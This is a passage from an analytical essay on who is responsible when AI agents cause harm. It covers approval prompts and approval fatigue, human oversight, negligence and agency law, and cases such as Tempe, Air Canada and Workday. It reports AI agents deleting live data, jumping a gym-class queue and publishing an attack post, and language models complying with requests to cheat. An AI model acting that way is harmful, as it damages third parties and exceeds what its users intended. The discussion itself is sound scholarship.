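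Keeping records on this scale would cost money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust is holding agents back more than a lack of record-keeping tools. Pet owners might also worry that a log of every instruction between agents could contain their names and their animals' test results.

Logs of handoffs would also leave out some of the decisions that mattered most in the recorded incidents. They would not show why somebody at PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, or why OpenAI's responders advised on 27 June that the test could continue. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes an older proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and others, called "reviewability", that would cover more of these decisions. An organisation would keep relevant records of the human decisions as well as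 the technical ones, beginning with what problem it wanted the system to solve and whom the system might affect.

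## Does approving an action make a person responsible for it?

An approval is one of the easier human decisions to record, since the software only has to log who pressed which key. Suppose the firm had set its coding agent to ask before running cloud commands. The employee sees a permission prompt with the command `delete_volume`, the name `bookings-old` and the setting `force`. She presses "yes", and the command deletes the clinics' records.

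### The last person who could have stopped it

The argument for blaming the employee is that the volume would have stayed intact if she had rejected the command. The command was in front of her, so she could see what the agent was about to do. She also agreed to this particular deletion, whereas the engineer who issued the account-wide token had only made a deletion possible.

The prompt also made it her job to check the command, a duty the gardener's neighbour didn't have. Similarly, a pharmacist who hands over a lethal dose can't excuse herself by saying that a doctor prescribed it, because part of her job is to catch the doctor's mistakes.

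A pharmacist checking a prescription has years of training, some knowledge of the patient, time to telephone the doctor, and a profession that will support her if she refuses. If she had to check a prescription every five seconds, from labels in a language she couldn't read, few people would blame her for missing an error. Responsibility ordinarily requires control and knowledge, so to be responsible for an action, an approver needs enough time and information, the skill to use that information, and a real power to refuse.

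### What a permission prompt gives the approver

The case for holding the employee responsible is weakest when it comes to what she knew. The prompt shows her a name and a command, but not that the clinics wrote to the volume a minute ago or that nobody can undo the deletion. The word "old" reinforces her original mistake. If the prompt had displayed the time of the last change, she would have had a fair chance to notice that mistake.

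Approvers differ in their skill at judging proposed actions. A database engineer would probably know what `force` does and might wonder why the agent needed it. An office manager who uses the same agent to tidy up files may not know, and a deployer who makes her the approver is then asking her to do a check she can't perform.

The condition of having enough time is hard to meet when there are many prompts, even though most prompts have no time limit. Anyone who spent two minutes investigating each of 200 prompts would need more than six and a half hours, and would have little reason to use an agent.

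She can always press a button to refuse, but whether that gives her real power depends on what happens next. If her manager expects the work by noon and has complained before about delays, she may reasonably feel that the firm wants her to press "yes". Refusing one command may also achieve little if the agent then tries to delete the volume another way.

A missing condition doesn't excuse her if its absence is her own fault. It would be her fault if, for example, the prompt had plainly stated that the volume held live bookings and she had approved it without reading it. The same applies to an experienced engineer who approves a command he doesn't understand when he could easily have asked a colleague.

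### How often users say yes

According to the newest published figures, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Anthropic took the figures from its own usage data and does not give the number of users or prompts behind them. It published them to explain why an automatic reviewer was replacing most prompts, so it had a reason to show prompts working badly.

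A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. Someone has to plant dangerous commands to find out whether reviewers notice them.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it let through. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

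The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which could explain some of the low score, since people might check a command more carefully if it targeted their own database. The low stakes explain the decline less well, because they were just as low at the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

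Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many probably just want the work done differently, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, a plan describes the work in terms its reader cares about, and one plan can cover many commands. The employee might have had no opinion about `force`, but she might well have questioned a plan to delete a volume that nobody had checked for live data.

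If six people in seven miss a dangerous command, it is hard to blame one of them much for missing it. A common failing can still be inexcusable when people could avoid it, as speeding drivers could by slowing down. But a person on her sixtieth prompt can't easily recover the attention she had for the first. More of the fault then lies with anyone who knows this and still makes her approval the only protection for live data. Deployers have had little excuse for not knowing it since August 2026.

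Someone who turns off the approval prompts never approves the particular deletion, but does decide to run the agent without that check. In Himmelreich's terms, this person controls the risk. The decision may be sensible in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable and reckless on a machine that stores a production token.

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten governance specialists, some of whom said that companies that deploy AI agents struggle to keep a person overseeing every agent and its decisions. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so the finding helps their employer's business, but it is easy to believe of a company with thousands of agents.

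### Moral crumple zones

When such a system fails, the person who approved the action may get more blame than they deserve. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

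One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and the reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

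Elish doesn't think human operators become "crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, in every complicated system. After the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and by the time the story came out, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She examines how people perceive blame and leaves legal liability aside.

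An approval log could encourage the same mistake with agents. It would show that the employee approved the action at 10:42, but not how little information she saw on the screen, unless somebody also kept a copy of the approval prompt.

### The Tempe crash

In the best-known recent case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Tempe's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

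The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It lists four contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

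The NTSB's full report describes how much Uber had left to the driver. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing mid-block. Uber had turned off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test equipment. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly so that the driver could take over. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to use emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe.

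Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB cites decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. It writes that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

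Even so, the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Records showed a television programme streaming to her phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. But according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

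Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that because Uber sent her out alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

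Both views are partly right. Vasquez had the time, information, skill and power to brake, so if the NTSB is right that she was looking at her phone, she deserves real blame. But her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, any more than one robber's guilt reduces an accomplice's. Uber's safety plan relied on a person watching an automated system for long periods, which people do badly, and Uber then removed the second operator, who might have told her to look up. Elish's description fits the criminal case, in which only the driver was charged.

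The employee at the veterinary software firm has a better excuse. She checked the screen she was supposed to check, and it did not show that the volume was live.

### Control without a button

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for control, neither of which requires a person to approve the system's actions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand both what the system is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This second condition is stricter than tracing blame to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink.

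Uber's car failed the first condition because it could not respond properly to a person crossing mid-block. A coding agent would do better if its framework checked when a volume last changed and blocked the deletion of any volume in use. It would then respond to a reason that the firm and the clinics share, even with no person watching. The employee's "yes" does little to meet either condition, because it didn't make the agent more sensitive to live data and she had no way to know what the token allowed. The engineer who issued the token is a better candidate for meeting the second condition.

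Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The employee wants a smaller bill, the clinics want their records, and a pet owner might want the firm to delete some of them. Someone has to decide whose reasons count for more before anyone can say whether a system tracks them.

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. Both would then go to public review.

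Green writes about governments, but his argument also applies to coding agents. A cautious firm might refuse to give an account-wide token to an agent that could delete things without asking, but agree if told that the agent asks first. If the approval prompt stops only one dangerous command in seven, the firm has accepted most of the danger because of a safeguard that rarely works.

A defender of oversight can reply that a weak check is better than none. The testers did catch six commands that the automatic reviewer missed, and a person can object to something nobody thought to write a rule against. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are often unreliable and proposes designing their role on the assumption that they may fail, much as democracies do with officials.

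Green can accept much of this, since he wants evidence that oversight works and doesn't want to ban it. The reply is right about a system that would be running anyway, because even six extra catches are then a gain. It fails when the system is running only because a human check was promised, since the fair comparison is then with not giving the agent the token.

### How delegation changes what people ask for

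Handing work to a machine can also change how the person behaves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people one US cent for each spot they reported on die rolls. Nobody else saw the rolls, so it was easy to lie. In the first experiment, with 597 people, some reported ten rolls themselves and others had a machine do it, giving it instructions in one of three ways.

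| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without spelling it out, which makes it easier for them to think of themselves as honest.

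The effect was smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people do with today's agents. Of 390 people who wrote out instructions, about a quarter described their own as asking for some cheating. That is close to the result for explicit rules, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. However, human assistants often refused to cheat even though they were paid to follow instructions, while three of the four language models complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating and the fourth with 79 per cent. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

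The stakes were a few cents and no customer lost anything, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many business owners would cheat. But the experiments do weaken the excuse of not knowing what an agent would do. A manager who tells an agent to cut missed appointments "whatever it takes", hoping not to learn how, is to blame for his own ignorance. An employee who asks an agent to clear out old storage, by contrast, isn't trying to avoid finding out what it does.

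### Whom people blame

Shared control of a car is the closest that these studies come to approval. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one of whom could override the other. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty software.

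In contrast, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed humans less than automated systems. Their own five studies are about a general-purpose AI that steals money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The first three rows below come from one study of about 160 people, and the last comes from another in which 80 people read that version of the scenario.

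| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second row, but with the AI described as a language model and a separate tool that acts on its instructions | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

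People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. When the AI had two parts, they put slightly more blame on the part that carried out the theft. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's blame ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the law removes the AI from the list of parties that can be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases. One of the four was about an AI that deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 69 gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One of them blamed the AI for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first".

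The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person, and divided the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI a share, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Arithmetic may explain much of this shift. If a juror who had given the AI 15 per cent scales up everyone else's share to make 100, the user's share rises although the juror's opinion of the user hasn't changed. Allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame for the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. A victim who receives extra blame could lose compensation because of something the AI did.

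Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues varied whether the user had approved the harmful act. We still don't know how much clicking "yes" adds to the blame people assign to the user, though this would be easy to test.

Such studies are good evidence of how a company can expect customers, newspapers and juries to react. They also give a little evidence about what blame is. People blamed the user much less when the AI chose the harmful act. If they had ignored who chose it, philosophers would have reason to doubt that control and knowledge matter as much as they think.

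The ratings are much weaker evidence of how much blame anyone deserves. In the second and fourth rows of the table, the user gives the same harmless instruction, yet the user's blame falls from 50 to 28 because the AI has two parts instead of one. Perhaps participants were ranking the parties against each other, in which case each score depends on who else is listed. The AI's high ratings are also doubtful evidence of deserved blame, since there are good reasons to think that today's agents can't deserve any. Some participants may have meant only that the AI caused the loss.

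To judge the employee fairly, an investigator would need facts that these short stories leave out, such as what her screen showed, how many prompts she had already answered that day, and what her manager said the last time she refused one.

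## What do deployers and users owe to the people an agent harms?

The clinics have lost their records, and somebody has to bear the cost, whatever the employee deserves. The clinics can sue the veterinary software firm under their contract, but the dog owner whose pet missed its operation has no contract with the firm. In England or the United States, she would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the firm's carelessness harmed her.

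### Negligence in four steps

Under English law, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets it out, she would have to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. American courts require much the same.

Suppose her dog dies because nobody operated in time. The law treats a dog as property, and a firm that stores surgical bookings can easily foresee that losing them might delay an operation, so she has a fair chance of showing that the firm owed her a duty. The breach would be issuing the account-wide token. To decide causation, the court would ask whether the dog would have lived if the firm had issued a narrower one. The firm would not be liable if the surgeon had been ill that day and nobody else could have operated.

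If she had only lost a day's wages, she would probably get nothing. Courts in both countries rarely make a careless party compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. That limits many claims about AI agents, which are more likely to lose people money or waste their time than to injure them.

The same steps apply to a private user. Suppose a man asks an agent to tidy a cloud folder he shares with his sister, and it deletes the only copy of her thesis. She would first have to persuade a court that a deleted file counts as damaged property, which is unsettled. The court would then compare her brother's conduct with that of a careful person at home. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), the English Court of Appeal excused a householder after a door handle he had fitted himself came off in a visitor's hand. He had been as careful as a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job, and he didn't owe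 the visitor what a professional owes a paying customer. The brother could probably be excused for not knowing what a token is, but not for ignoring a warning that the deletion was permanent.

### What a precaution is worth

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). On this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

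B < P × L

Suppose requiring a person to confirm every deletion would cost the veterinary software firm $2,000 a year, mostly in staff time. Without that step, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a deletion that costs $500,000. P × L is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000. The step costs less than that, so omitting it is careless.

L includes everyone's losses. If $450,000 of the damage would fall on the clinics, the firm's own expected loss is only $500 a year, and it would save money by skipping the step. Making the firm pay for the clinics' losses too removes that saving.

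The calculation also assumes that the confirmation step always works, but P should be how much a precaution reduces the chance of an accident. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. If the firm's staff did no better, the step would cost $2,000 and prevent $680 of expected loss. It would have to stop at least 40 per cent of the bad deletions to be worth its cost. The last two rows of the table below use invented figures for how well each precaution works.

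| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of losses prevented | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step that always works | $2,000 | 100% | $5,000 | Yes |
| Prompt that staff heed as rarely as Anthropic's testers did | $2,000 | 13.6% | $680 | No |
| Prompt that shows when anyone last used the volume | $2,000 | 60% | $3,000 | Yes |
| Token that works only on test storage | $100 | 90% | $4,500 | Yes |

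A firm could therefore defend itself by arguing that a bare prompt would have been nearly useless. But it could then be asked why it hadn't issued the narrow token, which was cheaper and better. With that token in place, the expected loss is $500 a year, so even a perfect confirmation step would no longer be worth $2,000.

Real cases seldom come with such figures. American judges usually tell juries to consider reasonable care without giving them a formula, and English courts weigh the same factors without multiplying them. The probability is especially hard to establish for agents, because a deployer rarely knows how often a given model deletes the wrong thing. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) identifies the likely substitutes for these figures as industry guidance, expert evidence, and questions about whether the defendant should have used AI at all and how it chose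 and tested the model.

### Careless clerks and careless software

If a clerk at the firm had carelessly deleted `bookings-old` by hand, the dog owner would not need to show that the managers had done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, can direct it, and is better able to pay or insure.

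Those reasons apply about as well to an AI agent, but vicarious liability doesn't, because it makes one person answer for another person's wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong for its deployer to answer for.

The firm thus pays automatically for the clerk's mistake, but if the agent makes the same mistake, the dog owner has to show that someone was careless. She may well be able to, because the firm is liable if either the engineer who issued the token or the employee who set the task was careless. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an employee's wrongful use of AI raises no special difficulty for an employer's liability. But if every employee took reasonable care, replacing the clerk with software has reduced the firm's liability.

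Some organisations cannot reduce their liability this way because they owe what English law calls a non-delegable duty. A hospital must make sure its patients receive careful treatment, whoever provides it. If an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust may have to pay even if it took every reasonable step. It can then ask a court to make the tool's developer contribute. Such duties are rare, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out, though they can also arise in schools, prisons and care homes. A private user rarely has employees or a duty of this kind, so the sister would have to show that her brother himself was careless.

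### Instruments, contracts and objective standards

A simple alternative is to treat the agent as its deployer's instrument, like a lorry or a chainsaw, so that what the agent does counts as part of what the deployer did. A court would then examine the deployer's conduct, and the deployer could not claim that the agent acted alone, a claim that California's AB 316 also rules out. But the owner of a chainsaw is normally liable only for using it carelessly, so the instrument view does not make anyone liable for a careful deployment.

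Treating software as an instrument has more effect in contract law. Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract, as can one party's electronic agent and a person, even if nobody reviewed what the software did. If a firm's AI purchasing agent orders 400 boxes of surgical gloves, the firm can't escape the contract merely because no employee saw the order. The same goes for a private user whose agent books a flight. The Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with somebody else's software, but that provision doesn't cover mistakes made by their own software.

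Section 14 doesn't settle what happens when an agent agrees to something its owner never wanted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), described by the Solicitors Journal, software had made trades at about 250 times the market price after a failure in a trading platform's systems. To decide whether a mistake made the contracts invalid, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program. The court could do this because the software followed fixed rules. The people who trained a language model had no belief about how many gloves the firm needed, so a court couldn't rely on their knowledge in the same way.

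Responsibility could also depend on how much authority the owner appeared to give the agent. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent to this role, but Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to borrow the rules about authority. An owner's settings, instructions and habit of letting similar actions pass might show what the owner allowed. A business that puts an agent on its website may be bound by what customers reasonably believe the agent can agree to. The answers are much less clear for consumers who send out their own agents.

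In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School warn that a company might avoid the many legal rules that depend on intent by having software, which has no intentions, do the work. They would hold the people behind the software to objective standards, judging them by what a reasonable person would have done rather than by what they intended. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce the care a person owes.

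How much this changes depends on whose conduct the court judges. A court that asks only whether the firm chose and supervised its agent reasonably is applying ordinary negligence. If it asks whether the agent did what a careful clerk would have done, the firm could lose even when all its staff were careful, because a careful clerk would have checked whether anyone was still using `bookings-old`. Only this stricter test closes the gap that vicarious liability leaves. It could be harsh on a firm whose agent makes fewer mistakes than its clerks did but occasionally makes one that no clerk would. The comparison with a clerk also fits private users badly, since the brother would never have hired someone to tidy his folder.

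### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held a deployer to something close to that stricter version. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but its answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

The British Columbia tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to make sure that what it told him was accurate, and he relied on the answer and paid more than he would have otherwise. Air Canada argued that he could have read the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another.

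The tribunal had little evidence about how the airline had built or checked the chatbot, so it inferred carelessness mostly from the wrong answer. That was reasonable because only the airline could have supplied the evidence, and it had not. An airline that produced thorough test results might have a stronger defense, though it would still have to explain why it let a chatbot answer questions about refunds. The decision came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

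English law would probably reach a similar result against a business. According to Slaughter and May, a court would probably treat statements on a company's website, including a chatbot's, as made by or for the company. The court would look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment. But someone who merely passes on an answer is probably not responsible for its accuracy if they make clear that it came from an AI and that they know nothing about the subject. That would protect most private users who forward a chatbot's advice to a friend.

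### Workday and its customers

Agency law can also make a deployer's supplier liable, because a company, unlike its software, can be an agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. He is Black, over 40 and disabled. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and his lawyers argue that Workday became an agent by doing part of the hiring.

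Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* follows the case through its first three years. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. In July she dismissed the second complaint's claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed claims that the software disadvantages some groups, intentionally or not. She reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out everyone over 40 would be different, because the employer would have made the decision.

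Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though employers cannot see how its software scores people. An agent must be subject to its principal's control, but he considers a right to control enough, and employers can change the settings, override a rejection or cancel the contract, even if they seldom do. His test is how much the vendor's output decides. If recruiters almost never depart from a vendor's recommendations, he would count the vendor as an agent even though a person has the final say. That seems right, given how often people approve what a machine proposes, but it means a vendor's liability could depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters review its recommendations.

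Chang also finds it telling that three "independent drafters" have reached this theory. But one is the legal team suing Workday, and another is the California regulator, which adopted its definition of "agent" after the judge's ruling. The legal effect of California's definition matters more than the support it gives the theory. Since October 2025, the state's employment rules have expressly covered anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system.

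In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims in the case to proceed on behalf of other applicants across the country. The ruling was preliminary, and the Northern District of California (2025) noted that Workday could later ask it to make each plaintiff sue alone. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California law could apply to Workday's screening even when the applicants and jobs were outside the state. She also allowed a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability to proceed. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

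In the latest ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) describes the two sides as still exchanging evidence. No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The theory gives an applicant a second company to sue but doesn't relieve the employers, whom the same laws cover directly. It rests on the wording of discrimination law, so the dog owner couldn't use it against the supplier of the firm's agent.

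### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics, published the fullest official attempt to apply existing law to AI on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement after a public consultation. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales, but not data protection or the use of AI by public authorities. It concludes that English law can deal with most such harm without a new set of liability rules.

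The statement is guidance and binds no court, but it may still influence judges. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce has a reason to sound confident, since part of its job is to promote English law to technology businesses. Its chairman, Vos (2026), said in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that companies will choose legal systems that are clear about AI liability.

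**Deployers.** In the taskforce's view, contracts will usually settle who pays among the companies in a supply chain, and negligence will usually govern claims by outsiders. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A professional could be careless by using a tool without investigating or testing it, or by failing to check its output. A professional could also be careless by not using AI, for example if a radiologist ignores a system that competent colleagues use and that would have found a cancer.

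A deployer can sometimes pay less if the injured party was also at fault. The taskforce thinks this is more likely when that party is a business, for instance one that ignored a supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. The firm might argue that the clinics should have kept their own copy of the week's bookings, but it could hardly argue that the dog owner should have done so.

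A developer that builds a tool for one purpose is more exposed to liability than one that trains a general-purpose model. The maker of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. A model developer is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A developer that sends out safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty, because it has taken on keeping the product safe. A&O Shearman doubts that this will discourage updates, because a developer that withholds one risks causing harm and breaching a duty it may owe anyway.

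**Misuse by others.** A knife manufacturer knows that some people stab others, but it isn't liable when they do, because the criminal made an independent decision. The taskforce applies the same reasoning to AI. A&O Shearman finds the comparison weak because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two exceptions, for AI that was "obviously dangerous" and for people who could and should have prevented the misuse. The second exception may matter more to a business deployer, which can often cut off an abuser's access.

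The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It compares the AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and an injury. For example, a nursery that leaves its gate open can't avoid liability by blaming a toddler who wanders into the road.

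That sentence probably means that a careless deployer cannot use the AI's independence as an excuse, although read alone it seems to make even careful deployers liable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses it under causation, and elsewhere the taskforce says that, without fault, the loss generally "lies where it falls", so a careful deployer would still win. The reference to a "kind" of act also helps claimants, because the dog owner would need to show only that agents were known to delete live data. The taskforce is less confident about systems of several agents that need little human input. It accepts that, without developing the law further, courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for those systems' behaviour.

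Proving causation may be harder than proving carelessness, because AI systems are opaque. The taskforce suggests testing causation by rerunning the system with different inputs or safeguards. If a deployer should have kept records and didn't, a court may judge the injured person's evidence generously and the deployer's critically, so businesses have a good reason to turn on their agents' logs.

Sometimes several parties are careless, and the harm would still have happened if any one of them had taken care. Suppose three firms' agents flood a clinic's booking site with requests at once, and any two would have been enough to crash it. Each firm can truthfully say that the site would have crashed without its agent. The taskforce sees no reason why courts could not hold each careless firm liable for materially contributing to the damage, as they already do in some cases of industrial disease.

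Private users receive less attention. Vos mentions a news report about Andrew, an Australian whose AI agent improperly moved him up the queue for gym classes. The people he displaced lost a place in a class. That loss is too small for a negligence claim, but they may fairly think he owes them an apology and the place.

Defamation is a more serious risk for such users. Under the statement, a person publishes an AI's words by participating in the publication or authorising it. They are more likely to count as a publisher if they read the text first or use AI to publish as part of a business. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might therefore have a better argument that they did not publish the post if they had not read it. That would give owners a bad incentive not to check posts, but they also have a reason to check them. Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable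 when no human has reviewed the text, so an owner who never looks could lose their best defence if a court decides that running the agent was enough to authorise the post.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Negligence law mostly decides what care was due after somebody has been hurt. The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance, and the most detailed ones apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A company that screens applicants with software like Workday's would have to:

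- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, stop using it if it seems to pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell applicants that it helps to decide about them

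Public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that assess credit, must also consider beforehand how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. People significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can often demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act has banned some practices since February 2025, including most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Since August 2026, deployers have also had to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

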